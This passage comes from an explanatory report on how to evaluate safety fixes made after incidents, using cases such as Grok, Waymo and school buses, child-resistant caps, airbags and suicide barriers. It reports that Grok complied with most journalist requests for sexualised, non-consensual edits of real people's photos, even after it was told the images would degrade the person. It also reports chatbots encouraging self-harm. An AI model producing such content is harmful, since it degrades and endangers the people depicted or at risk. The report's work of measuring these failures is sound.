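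Low use can be a product of design. Fairplay's testers found that a teenager who wanted notifications only for friends' messages had to work through 50 switches on 10 screens. Reporting tools suffer from the same problem. By Meta's own estimate, which Fairplay cites, fewer than 1% of users report a harmful experience, and only 2% of those who report one get help:

0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002

At most two in every 10,000 people who have a harmful experience therefore get help from Instagram, even though the reporting button works.

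### Grok's image limits

The same method works on chatbots. Reporters have used it on ChatGPT's parental controls, but its most revealing use so far was on Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of X, Musk's social network, can send Grok requests in public posts, and it replies publicly. In December 2025, many began asking it to undress women in photographs.

*AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), by AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms, reports that 53% of a sample of 20,000 images generated by Grok's account between 25 December and 1 January showed people in minimal clothing, most of them women. Nolan's *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (2026) reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh tracked the account for 24 hours and counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour. The five other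 leading sites for such images averaged 79 an hour.

On 9 January X limited Grok's image generation to paying subscribers, but people could still generate images free in the separate Grok app, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). On 14 January X announced "technological measures" to prevent the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that the measures applied to subscribers too. X also said it would block such images in places where they were illegal.

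The public account's output changed a great deal. AI Forensics found that by 13 and 14 January, fewer than 10% of the account's images showed people in minimal clothing. The drop happened before X announced its technological measures, or at the latest on the same day, so the subscriber limit or unannounced changes by X probably caused it.

Elsewhere, Grok still produced sexualised images. Nine journalists tested it for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). They uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding, falsely, that the person hadn't consented. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests, or 82%, between 14 and 16 January. In 17 of those cases, the journalists had told it that they would use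 the picture to degrade the person. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests every time, so refusing them was clearly technically possible. xAI responded to questions with "Legacy Media Lies".

The journalists tried again on 27 and 28 January, and Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests, or 67%. The apparent improvement could be due to chance, since with batches this small a gap at least that wide would appear about one time in ten even if nothing had changed.

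According to Desmarais in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, AI Forensics also examined 2,000 user conversations with Grok on 19 January. The overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity. These conversations can't show how often Grok refuses, and some of the people in them may have been imaginary, but they do show that users could still generate this content through Grok's website.

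The restriction worked on the public account but not in the chatbot, so testing only one of them would have been misleading. The fall on the public account helped the women concerned, because 95% of requests to it were replies to other people's posts, and everyone reading the thread could see the results. But X had restricted only one outlet for the images. Anyone could still make a degrading picture of a colleague in the app and pass it round the office, which was one of the scenarios the journalists invented.

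Checks in the following months also found partial improvement. In June 2026 researchers told WIRED, a technology magazine, that filters added since January seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people. But WIRED's reporters found dozens of sexualised images and videos made without consent on Grok's website, many of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. The company removed them after the magazine asked about them. Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, concluded an investigation the same month. The safeguards had halved incidents of sexualised deepfakes, according to IAPP's *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law*, but his office found that the companies had not shown that the safeguards fully dealt with the problem. The companies refused to suspend the image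 generator but agreed to quarterly reports and independent audits, according to MLT Aikins' *What the OPC’s Grok decision means for your organization*.

### Covert tests at airports

Long before social media existed, governments secretly tested safety measures added after incidents. In the United States, undercover officials carry fake weapons and bomb parts through airport checkpoints to see whether screeners notice.

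Airports limited liquids in hand luggage in 2006, after British police uncovered a plot to blow up airliners with liquid explosives. The following year, investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, carried components for explosive and incendiary devices through checkpoints at 19 American airports. Most of the screeners seemed to be following their procedures. This is an example of means–ends decoupling, in which a measure is carried out but doesn't achieve its purpose. At one checkpoint, an officer stopped an investigator from taking a small unlabelled bottle of medicated shampoo on board but missed a prohibited liquid that was part of a device.

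In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover teams from the Department of Homeland Security had smuggled mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The department reassigned the acting head of the screening agency and ordered retraining. Two years later ABC reported that screeners had failed about 80% of a new round of tests. If both figures are right, screeners went from catching about 4% of the items to about 20%, but the government keeps the official results secret, so the public can't check. Testing also doesn't guarantee repairs. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office reported that the screening agency had not formally resolved any of nine vulnerabilities that covert tests had uncovered since 2015.

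An airport checkpoint can fail nearly every test in years when the harm it is meant to prevent never occurs. Nobody has bombed an airliner leaving an American airport since the attacks of 2001. Very few people try, the police catch some of them before they reach the airport, and even poor screening may deter others.

A feature can also work as described without reducing harm. An app could pass every test of whether it blocks messages from adult strangers, while adults who prey on children register as 15-year-olds. A time limit could shut Instagram after an hour, and the teenager could open another app and sleep no more than before. Fairplay's testers said that they had not measured how often teenagers come to harm, and that this would take large surveys of users. Test accounts also can't confirm or refute Meta's main defence of Teen Accounts, that teenagers now have less unwanted contact,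 because that is a claim about real teenagers.

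## Measure whether harm fell more than it would have anyway

Test accounts can show that a feature works, but finding out whether it helped requires counting harm to real people. Companies usually present these counts by comparing the months before and after a fix. A drop proves little, because companies add incident-driven features after unusually bad periods, which tend to end on their own.

### Why bad years are followed by better ones

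If 1,000 identical factories each average four injuries a year, and the injuries happen independently and at random, the yearly counts will follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for such events. In a given year, about four-fifths of the factories will have between two and six injuries, but about 51 will have eight or more through bad luck alone.

Head office sends a safety poster to those 51 factories, and the poster does nothing. In the bad year they averaged about 8.7 injuries each. The next year they average four, like all the others:

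(8.7 − 4) ÷ 8.7 = 54%

A manager could truthfully report that injuries fell by 54% in the factories that put up the poster. This is regression to the mean, in which an unusually bad period tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, whatever anyone does. Luck would explain less of the fall in real factories, because some of the worst 51 really would be more dangerous than the rest. An evaluator can check for regression to the mean by looking at several earlier years, or at equally bad factories that received no poster.

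A company with only one product has the same problem, since a scandal usually decides when it acts.

A claim about school buses in Austin, Texas, has a similar weakness. The school district there films drivers who illegally pass its stopped buses and sends them tickets. About 98% of drivers ticketed in the first semester did not get a second ticket, an assistant police chief said in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. The tickets may deter people, but the 98% figure isn't evidence of that, because most drivers would get no ticket in a semester anyway. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that the district had mailed about 6,700 tickets since August. If the city has half a million drivers (a round number for illustration), nearly 99% of them would get no ticket in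 a semester.

### Other reasons why counts change

Publicity changes what people report. After a death makes the news, relatives search phones they would otherwise have left alone, and journalists look for similar cases. Reports can then rise while harm falls, and drop once interest fades even if nothing has improved.

The number of users changes too. ChatGPT grew from 140 million weekly users in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, according to figures collected in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). If the number of people harmed had stayed level over those two years, the rate per user would have fallen by more than 80%. When a product loses users, the number of people harmed can fall while the rate per user rises.

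Companies and lawmakers also tend to make several changes at once after a scandal, as Congress did after the Colgan crash, so counts of harm alone can't separate their effects.

### Study designs that supply a comparison

Researchers have several ways to estimate the counterfactual, each of which depends on an assumption.

An interrupted time series uses many counts of harm from before the feature was added, such as three years of monthly figures. The researcher projects that trend forward and checks whether the later counts fall below it. A long baseline reduces the risk of mistaking regression to the mean for an effect of the feature, because one bad month has little influence on the trend. This comparison is valid only if the old trend would have continued without the feature and nothing else changed at the same time.

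Difference-in-differences compares the change in a group that got the feature with the change in a group that did not. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors but kept it for adults, so a researcher with the right records could compare its 16- and 17-year-old users with those aged 18 and 19. In an invented example, hospital visits for self-harm fall from 200 to 140 in the younger group and from 100 to 80 in the older one. The older group's 20% fall suggests that the younger group's visits would have dropped to 160 without the ban. The ban would then account for 20 of the 60 fewer visits. This assumes that visits would have fallen by the same percentage in both groups without the ban, which would be wrong if, for instance, a new counselling programme had reached only schoolchildren.

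Sometimes no single group is similar enough to serve as a comparison. If one country requires a feature, a researcher can build a synthetic control, a weighted average of other countries' rates of harm that closely matches that country's rate before the requirement. The average after the requirement estimates what the country's rate would have been without the feature. The researcher has to assume that the match would have lasted and that the feature did not affect the other countries. The second assumption fails if the company changes its product everywhere.

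In a staggered rollout, a company releases the feature to different groups on different dates and compares the groups that have it with those still waiting. The groups need to be similar, and a random order is the best way to ensure that. If the company starts with the places that have just had the most incidents, regression to the mean will again make the feature look more effective than it is.

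A randomised holdout is usually the most convincing design. The company randomly chooses some users to go without the feature for a time. Because chance alone decided the groups, a large enough difference in harm must come from the feature. This assumes that one group doesn't affect the other, which is doubtful for messaging, because a teenager without a filter can send abuse to a teenager who has one. The researcher also has to find out what happened to people who left the product.

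Outsiders can run an interrupted time series, a difference-in-differences study or a synthetic control if hospitals, police or regulators publish suitable counts. They can also analyse a staggered rollout if the company discloses the dates and groups. Only the company can run a randomised holdout or randomise the order of a rollout, because it controls who gets a feature and when, but a regulator could order it to do so. Technology companies already run randomised tests on design details such as button colour.

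### How many events a study needs

Even a well-designed study fails if it has too few events. Suppose a feature cuts a harm by 30%, and a researcher compares equal periods before and after it. The usual standard accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and demands 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The number of events needed in the earlier period is roughly:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + 1/0.7) ÷ (ln 0.7)² ≈ 150

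Here 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk, 0.84 to the 80% power, and 0.7 to the share of harm that remains. The formula gives about 150 events before the feature, with about 105 expected after it. Detecting a 50% fall requires only about 50 earlier events, while detecting a 10% fall requires about 1,500. These are minimums, since the formula assumes that only chance and the feature affect the counts.

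Holdouts raise hard ethical questions because serious injuries are rare, so many people have to go without the safeguard. Suppose one in 10,000 of a chatbot's users seriously injures themselves each year. To observe 150 injuries in the group without the safeguard, the company would have to leave 1.5 million people unprotected for a year. If the safeguard prevents 30% of injuries, about 45 of those people would suffer an injury it could have prevented. Most of them would not know they were in a study, and some would be children.

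The case for a holdout is that nobody knows in advance whether the safeguard works. It might do harm, like the prescribing block that delayed some patients' treatment. A company that releases an untested feature to everyone is also experimenting on its users, but without the comparison group that would reveal a mistake.

Withholding a safeguard from a comparison group is easier to defend when experts disagree about whether it helps than when good evidence already supports it or the company is merely curious about the size of the benefit. If a company can't release the feature to everyone at once, it can choose who goes first by lottery without making more people wait. Companies can also compare two versions of a safeguard, so that everyone gets some protection, and let an independent committee stop the study if one group fares clearly worse.

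### What AI incident databases can show

The best-known public collections of AI harms are the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. Both gather news reports. Mengesha and colleagues searched both collections for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged a US user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
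|---|---|---|
| **AI Incident Database:** matching entries | 2 | 12 |
| Individual cases among them | 2 | 6 |
| **OECD monitor:** matching entries | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases after removing duplicates and general articles | 1 | 3 |

The other six matches in the AI Incident Database for 2025 were three reports of safety tests and three general accounts, such as one based on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. Two of those general accounts pushed the database's estimated harm count for the year above 10,000 and account for most of the sharp rise in the raw totals.

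There are far fewer individual cases than the 150 a study would need to detect a 30% fall. The rise from two to six could easily be chance, since a split at least that uneven would occur nearly 30% of the time even if nothing had changed. Even having no cases in 2025 would not have shown that the chatbots had become safer, because if the true average were two cases a year, about one year in seven would have none.

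The bias would remain even with more entries. Mengesha and colleagues note that news-based databases over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English. A suicide is likely to appear only if someone finds the conversation and tells a journalist or a lawyer. A new lawsuit can also bring an old death to light, so the number of entries depends partly on when lawsuits are filed. Many of these cases involve allegations that no court has ruled on. The databases also don't record how many people used the chatbots safely.

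To avoid this problem, the researchers estimated the totals from other sources. They estimated that US chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot responded badly rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, but the share fell from 60% to about 33%.

The estimate shows why usage matters, but it relies heavily on OpenAI's own ratings of its models' responses, which the researchers applied to every company's chatbots. It also counts responses, which are only an intermediate measure of harm. The researchers' model gave 59% weight to harm per conversation falling while use grew. They acknowledge that current data would be hard to match to the dates of any particular intervention.

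The databases are more useful for finding out what can go wrong, because one well-documented death can reveal a failure that no tester had thought to look for.

### Waymo and Austin's school buses

Waymo, the self-driving taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, is a rare case in which an outside party counted the violations. Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the Austin Independent School District has cameras on all 519 of its buses. The district's counts of illegal passes therefore depend less on publicity than news reports do.

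The cameras caught Waymo cars illegally passing buses 19 times between 19 August 2025, the first day of school, and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Waymo explained the cause in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator. After a software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September, a car might stop for a bus, wrongly calculate that it was in the way, and drive on. Waymo corrected the software across the fleet between 5 and 17 November.

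Waymo told the district on 5 November that updates were in place. Austin ISD (2025) replied on 20 November that five more violations had occurred since then and that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". But all five had happened by 14 November, when some cars may still have been waiting for the correction. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* reported a violation on 1 December, which is better evidence that the correction fell short because every affected car had received it by then. FOX 7 Austin lists four more violations, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, and NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) adds another on 14 January.

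Waymo finished updating its cars' software on 17 November. The formal recall it filed on 10 December covered that same update and added no new software. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that the recall failed to stop the violations, but any comparison should use 17 November as the date of the change.

| Period | Violations in Austin | School weeks (approximate) | Violations per school week |
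|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update: 19 August to 4 November | 14 | 11 | 1.3 |
| During the rollout: 5 to 17 November | 5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| After the update: 18 November to 14 January | 6 | 5 | 1.2 |

The last row subtracts three weeks for Thanksgiving and Christmas, and on that basis the rate of violations barely changes after the update. If those weeks were counted, the rate after the update would be about 0.7 a week, and the update would seem to have cut violations by more than 40%. The counts are so small that they are compatible with anything from a 70% fall to more than a doubling.

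The update could also have fixed the software fault completely without ending the violations, because they had more than one cause. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, so at least seven of the first 19 Austin violations were not on its list. The NTSB found that on 12 January a Waymo car stopped for a bus and asked a remote human assistant whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus, as did five human drivers.

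Other changes make the update's effect harder to isolate. The November release also further improved how the cars behave around school buses. In early December, Waymo spent four hours testing two cars with seven of the district's buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travelled to and from school, but the company refused. If Waymo had agreed, violations would have almost stopped whether or not the software worked.

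Waymo's cars also drove more over time. They had driven 3.22 million miles in Austin without a human driver by the end of June 2025, according to EVMagz. Waymo put the total at 10.72 million by the end of December and 21.06 million by the end of June 2026. So the cars drove about 7.5 million miles in the second half of 2025 and 10.3 million in the first half of 2026.

There were 23 known violations in Austin in the second half of 2025, or 3.1 per million miles. The only violations reported for the first half of 2026 are those of 12 and 14 January and one on 25 March, or 0.3 per million miles. That would be a fall of about 90%, but the public list may be incomplete, and miles are a crude measure of exposure because a car that drives mostly at night may never encounter a school bus.

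NHTSA's findings give reason to doubt that the public list is complete. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the regulator opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified took place after the update. Only seven of the 26 Austin violations with known dates took place after the update, so the regulator must have counted incidents elsewhere or incidents that the district did not publicise. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the regulator's filing marks the total as confidential.

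Even so, most incidents coming after the update doesn't show that it failed. Waymo drove roughly three times as many miles in Austin between the update and June 2026 as between the start of term and the update. If the regulator's count covered those months and the fleet grew similarly elsewhere, about 77% of incidents would have come after an update that had no effect, and about 62% after one that halved the incident rate.

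The best evidence of improvement is more recent. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, reports Waymo's statement that it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026. Austin's schools were open for about 20 weeks between March and early November 2026. At the old rate of 1.3 violations a week, the district alone would have recorded about 26, and chance could not plausibly explain a drop to zero. If the statement is right, and the district was still checking its footage and sending tickets as before, something reduced the violations. It probably wasn't the November 2025 update alone, because violations continued for four months after it.

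Human drivers could serve as the missing comparison group, since the same cameras film them. Their weekly citations would show whether violations were falling generally, and would account for holidays and broken cameras. Waymo could provide a better measure of exposure by publishing how often its cars met a stopped school bus each week, which software they were running, and how often a remote assistant was involved. Illegal passes are precursor events, lesser failures that are common enough to count, so researchers could look for a change without waiting for a child to be hit.

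## Reactive measures that reduced harm in other industries

The cameras on Austin's school buses recorded too few violations to show whether Waymo's update worked. Older industries have had decades to count deaths, crashes and spills, and there is now good evidence that some of the measures they adopted after a publicised harm worked.

### Child-resistant caps

In the 1960s many American children swallowed aspirin and other medicines from ordinary bottles, and some died. Congress responded with the Poison Prevention Packaging Act of 1970, which the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) administers. The Act requires packaging that is hard for small children to open but manageable for adults, as the CPSC's *Poison Prevention Packaging* (2005) explains. The requirement took effect for aspirin in 1972 and for most oral prescription medicines in 1974.

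Some young children can open child-resistant caps. A package passes the official test if at least 80% of a panel of children aged 42 to 51 months still can't open it after ten minutes and a demonstration. Pharmacy Times (2007) describes a news investigation in which children aged three to eight easily opened containers that appeared to meet the standard.

Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the CPSC, published the best-known estimate of the caps' effect in 1996. He compared death rates from prescription medicines before and after the rule, allowing for changes in how much medicine people took and for the general decline in accidental child deaths. He concluded that the caps had prevented about 1.4 deaths a year per million children under five, a fall of about 45% from the rate he would otherwise have expected. With about 17 million children of that age, the total from 1974 to 1992 comes to:

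1.4 × 17 × 19 ≈ 450 deaths

Rodgers's own total was about 460 deaths prevented. In 2002 he estimated that child-resistant caps on aspirin had cut child deaths by 34%, preventing about 90 by 1990. CPSC's *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* gives a higher figure, about 700 for aspirin and prescription medicines together. All these totals depend on an estimate of how many children would have died without the packaging.

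The economist W. Kip Viscusi thought the caps might have made parents careless, since they could leave off caps they found awkward, or trust the caps and leave bottles within reach. He found no significant fall in aspirin poisonings after 1972, and an upward shift in poisonings from painkillers in general. In *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation* (1985), he looked at the agency's rules more broadly and concluded that any benefit was too small to estimate reliably.

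Some parents did behave as he described. In 18% of one set of accidental poisonings reported by the CDC, the US public health agency, someone had failed to close the cap properly. Other families kept medicines loose or moved them to a different container. But those figures don't show that parents had been more careful with ordinary bottles.

Viscusi counted poisonings and Rodgers counted deaths, so both could be partly right. A stiff cap may slow a child down enough that she swallows three tablets instead of thirty, which would still count as a poisoning. Paracetamol was also replacing aspirin in American homes during the 1970s, and the rule didn't cover it until 1980, so poisonings from it would probably have risen anyway. Carelessness may have cancelled some of the benefit, but the evidence on deaths suggests it didn't cancel all of it. The CPSC changed its test in the 1990s to address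 the problem of awkward caps, and adults aged 50 to 70 now have to be able to open the packages.

### Weaker airbags

Early airbags inflated with enough force to kill a small child sitting close to the dashboard. One reason was a federal crash test in which a car hit a rigid barrier at 30 miles an hour and the airbag had to protect an unbelted adult male dummy. In March 1997, after several children had died, the car safety regulator NHTSA began to allow a gentler test on a sled. Most manufacturers then reduced the force of their airbags, starting with the 1998 models.

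NHTSA investigated suspected airbag deaths individually. It confirmed 53 in 1997 and nine in 2003, with four more unconfirmed. The number of cars with airbags rose steeply over those years, so deaths per airbag-equipped car fell even faster.

Those counts can't show how much of the fall came from the weaker airbags, because the government also introduced starker warning labels, allowed some owners to fit an off switch, and urged parents to put children in the back seat. NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* (2010) attributes the fall to a joint effort by government, industry and the media.

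Comparing cars that have the earlier airbags with cars that have the redesigned ones avoids much of this problem. Kahane (2006), in *An Evaluation of the 1998-1999 Redesign of Frontal Air Bags*, found that children aged 12 and under in the front seat had a 45% lower risk of death with the redesigned airbags than with the earlier ones. A campaign about back seats can't easily explain that difference, because it would have reached the owners of old and new cars alike. Other improvements in the newer cars, or more careful owners, might explain part of it.

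Despite earlier concerns, later studies did not find that weaker airbags protected adults less overall. Researchers continued to disagree about the most violent crashes.

NHTSA then required more advanced airbags, designed to switch off or inflate gently when a child is in the seat. When NHTSA compared them with the 1998 type, drivers' risk of death in frontal crashes was 4% lower and front passengers' was 2% higher, but chance could explain both differences. By then, few deaths caused by airbags remained to prevent. A company's success with one safety measure therefore doesn't show that its next one will also reduce harm.

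### Double hulls

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled more than 11 million gallons of crude oil. The Oil Pollution Act, which followed in August 1990, required new tankers to have double hulls and set a timetable for removing large single-hulled tankers from American waters, with most excluded after 2010, according to the National Academies. In a double-hulled ship, a rock can tear the outer hull without reaching the oil. The Coast Guard estimated that a double hull would have more than halved the Exxon Valdez spill.

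*The effectiveness of double hulls in reducing vessel-accident oil spillage* (Yip, Talley and Jin, 2011) analysed individual accidents that the Coast Guard investigated from 2001 to 2008. It used tobit regression, which suits data with many zeros, such as accidents in which no oil escapes. A double hull reduced the average spill by 62% for tanker ships but only 20% for tank barges. The true benefits would be larger if the Coast Guard was less likely to investigate accidents that spilled no oil.

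The main objection is that spills were becoming rarer anyway. A National Academies committee attributed the fall in American spillage between 1991 and 1995 to several developments, including greater awareness among shipowners. Most of the fleet still had single hulls then, so double hulls can't have caused much of the fall. The regression avoids this problem because it compares ships that had accidents in the same few years. However, double-hulled ships were newer on average, and their owners may have run them better.

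The study's result is also narrower than the claim that double hulls reduced oil pollution by 62%. The *double hull tanker review* from PWSRCAC, a citizens' council set up after the Exxon Valdez spill, points out that a second hull limits the damage after a ship runs aground but does not prevent the grounding. Spilled oil is also only an intermediate measure of harm to people, though it is close to the harm that Congress wanted to prevent.

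### Ground-proximity warnings

On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 flew into a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington's Dulles airport. All 92 people on board died. The crew had descended too early after a misunderstanding over what their approach clearance allowed. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) soon ordered airlines to fit large aircraft with a ground-proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when the aircraft is dangerously low or approaching the ground too fast.

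The alarm does not depend on why the crew made a mistake, so it can help with a confusing chart, a misread altimeter or distraction. But the pilots still have to respond. In 1978 a National Airlines jet came down in the water short of Pensacola, Florida, after the flight engineer had switched the warning off, and three passengers drowned.

The evidence that the devices reduced harm is weaker than the evidence for caps or airbags. One often-repeated count puts fatal crashes in which a working large passenger aircraft flew into the ground at about 3.5 a year before the devices arrived and about two a year soon afterwards. At those rates, there would be 17 or 18 crashes in the five years before and 10 in the five years after. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in five.

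After the crash, the FAA also clarified the air traffic control rules on when pilots may descend, and NASA set up a confidential system for crews to report near misses. Either change could have prevented some crashes. But there is some evidence that the warning helped. Such crashes became rarer even as air traffic grew, and investigators could see from flight recorders whether an alarm had sounded and what the pilots did next.

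Those investigations also showed that the original device gave little notice of a steep slope ahead, because it measured the aircraft's height above the ground directly below. In December 1995 an American Airlines jet hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, about 12 seconds after its warning began, and 159 people died. By then engineers had developed a version that compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain. The FAA made such systems compulsory in 2000, and this second reactive measure corrected much of the weakness in the first.

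### The Golden Gate Bridge net

At least 1,700 people died by suicide at San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge between its opening in 1937 and 2008. Bereaved families campaigned for a barrier for years. The bridge's managers completed a $224 million steel net below the walkways in January 2024, according to KTVU's *Golden Gate Bridge suicide prevention net a success two years in*.

Shin, Pirkis and colleagues (2025), in *Change in suicides during and after the installation of barriers*, used monthly figures from the bridge district, the public body that runs the bridge:

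| Period | Suicides | Suicides per month | Interventions per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: January 2000 to July 2018 | 554 | 2.48 | 8.2 |
| During installation: August 2018 to December 2023 | 119 | 1.83 | 14.4 |
| After: 2024 | 8 | 0.67 | 11.0 |

An intervention means staff, police or a passer-by stopped someone who seemed about to attempt suicide. Deaths fell by 73% from the first period to the last (95% confidence interval 46% to 87%). The baseline covers more than 18 years, so a single bad year can't account for the fall.

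Four people died at the bridge in 2025. Adding these deaths to the researchers' figures gives a fall of about 80%, with an interval of roughly 64% to 89%. Over those two years, 12 people died there, compared with about 60 expected at the old rate.

More frequent interventions might explain the smaller decline in deaths during construction, but not the further decline that followed, because interventions became less common as deaths fell. There were 94 interventions in 2025, about half the annual average (Maxwell, 2026, *Surfers Help Rescue Person From Water After Jump From Golden Gate Bridge*). Fewer people may now be going to the bridge intending to die.

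People deterred by the net may have attempted suicide elsewhere, as its opponents expected. Shin and colleagues had no data to check this. In 1978, the Berkeley researcher Richard Seiden published a study of 515 people whom the highway patrol had stopped from jumping off the same bridge between 1937 and 1971. Fewer than 6% had later died by suicide, according to Paper Tiger's *Golden Gate Bridge Suicide Deterrent Nets Offer a ‘Second Chance’*. That is strong evidence that suicidal people don't always find another way. But the people in Seiden's study had met a police officer, and perhaps a doctor afterwards, so they had more help than someone who sees a net and goes home.

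In Washington, DC, suicides at the Ellington Bridge fell by 90% after the city put up a fence in 1986, and they didn't rise at the equally high bridge next to it. *Cost-effectiveness of Installing Barriers at Bridge and Cliff Sites for Suicide Prevention* combined the results of several studies and found 84% fewer suicides at bridges with barriers. It estimated a 1% rise at nearby sites, with an interval from a 15% fall to a 20% rise.

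Early evaluations can miss a safety measure's long-term effect. Four years after Toronto finished a suicide barrier on the Bloor Street Viaduct, researchers found that deaths had shifted to other bridges. The same group's 11-year follow-up, *Did the suicide barrier work after all?* (Sinyor, Schaffer and colleagues, 2017), found that total deaths at the city's bridges had fallen from 18.8 to 10.0 a year, adjusted for population, with no lasting rise at the other bridges. The researchers suspect that press coverage of the barrier caused some of the early deaths elsewhere.

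The Toronto figures are less reassuring about buildings. Suicides by methods other than jumping fell by 16% over the period, while deaths at buildings rose from 38.1 to 41.2 a year. The rise is small enough to be chance, but if deaths at buildings had also fallen by 16%, there would have been about 32 a year.

A study of Melbourne's West Gate Bridge leaves a similar doubt. *Structural intervention at one bridge decreases the overall jumping suicide rate* (Dwyer, Spittal and colleagues, 2023) reports that after a barrier went up, suicides by jumping across the state of Victoria were 65% lower than expected from a model that allowed for population growth and the trend over time. The unadjusted figures changed much less. Jumping fell from 4.6% of the state's suicides to 3.6%, and jumping deaths at places other than bridges rose from 93 in 110 months to 143 in 105 months. In the model, that rise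 is part of the wider trend. If some of it came from people jumping elsewhere because of the barrier, the 65% figure is too high.

The researchers found no change in total suicides in Victoria. But the bridge had accounted for under 2% of them, and the estimate had a margin of error of about 9%, so the researchers could not have detected the benefit even if no one saved at the bridge later died by suicide.

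Together, these studies make it very likely that the Golden Gate net prevents deaths at the bridge and fairly likely that most of the people it saves do not die elsewhere. Confirming the second conclusion would require death records from the whole San Francisco area over many more years. Maxwell (2026), in *Golden Gate Bridge Suicide Net Inspires New Federal Barrier Bill*, reports that two senators have already proposed federal grants for similar barriers, along with research into which ones work best.

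### WhatsApp's forwarding limits

In 2017 and 2018, false rumours about child kidnappers spread through India, many of them on the messaging service WhatsApp, and mobs attacked strangers. IndiaSpend, a data journalism site, counted 69 attacks and 33 deaths between January 2017 and early July 2018. Under pressure from the Indian government, WhatsApp began labelling forwarded messages. In July 2018 it announced a test that would stop users in India from forwarding a message to more than five chats at once, and in January 2019 it extended that limit worldwide.

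WhatsApp can't read its users' encrypted messages, so it limited the forwarding of all messages, whatever their content. A rumour could still spread quickly under the new limit of five chats, because each chat could be a group of up to 256 people. One user could therefore reach more than 1,200 people with a single forward. Users could also get around the limit by copying the text into a new message.

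WhatsApp said that its limits had reduced forwarding by about 25%. In April 2020 it limited messages that had already been forwarded many times to one chat at a time, and later reported a 70% drop in such messages. Both figures come from WhatsApp and measure the spread of messages.

Academic researchers had to rely on simulations. In 2019 Melo and colleagues modelled the spread of messages through public WhatsApp groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia, treating a message like an infection. They found that forwarding limits could delay a message's spread considerably but would not stop highly viral content. A delay might give police time to deny a rumour, or it might only postpone an attack.

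No one appears to have published a study of whether the limits reduced violence. Any fall in attacks after July 2018 could be regression to the mean, because WhatsApp acted at the end of an exceptionally bad period. Police forces were also running awareness campaigns and arresting people who spread rumours, which could have reduced attacks too. India's official crime statistics did not provide a reliable count of lynchings, and in 2019 another wave of kidnapping rumours led to more mob attacks in the north. The limits may have saved lives, but the 25% drop in forwarded messages doesn't show how many attacks they prevented, if any.

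### What the successes have in common

Four traits might explain why the better-documented measures worked.

| Measure | On by default | Built into the product | Required by law | Harm counted by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child-resistant caps | Yes, though patients can ask for ordinary caps | Yes | Yes | Yes, from death records |
| Weaker airbags | Yes | Yes | No, the regulator permitted them | Yes, by NHTSA |
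| Double hulls | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by the Coast Guard |
| Ground-proximity warnings | Yes | Yes, but pilots must respond | Yes | Yes, by crash investigators |
| Golden Gate net | Yes | Yes | No, the bridge district chose to build it | Partly, since the district supplied the figures |
| WhatsApp's limits | Yes | Yes | No, but the government applied pressure | No published study |

All six share the first two traits, as the hierarchy of controls would predict. But these traits don't guarantee success. Instagram's search restrictions were also built in and on by default, and a misspelled search got around them. The traits aren't essential either. The campaign to move children into the back seat depended entirely on parents, and it probably saved some children from airbags.

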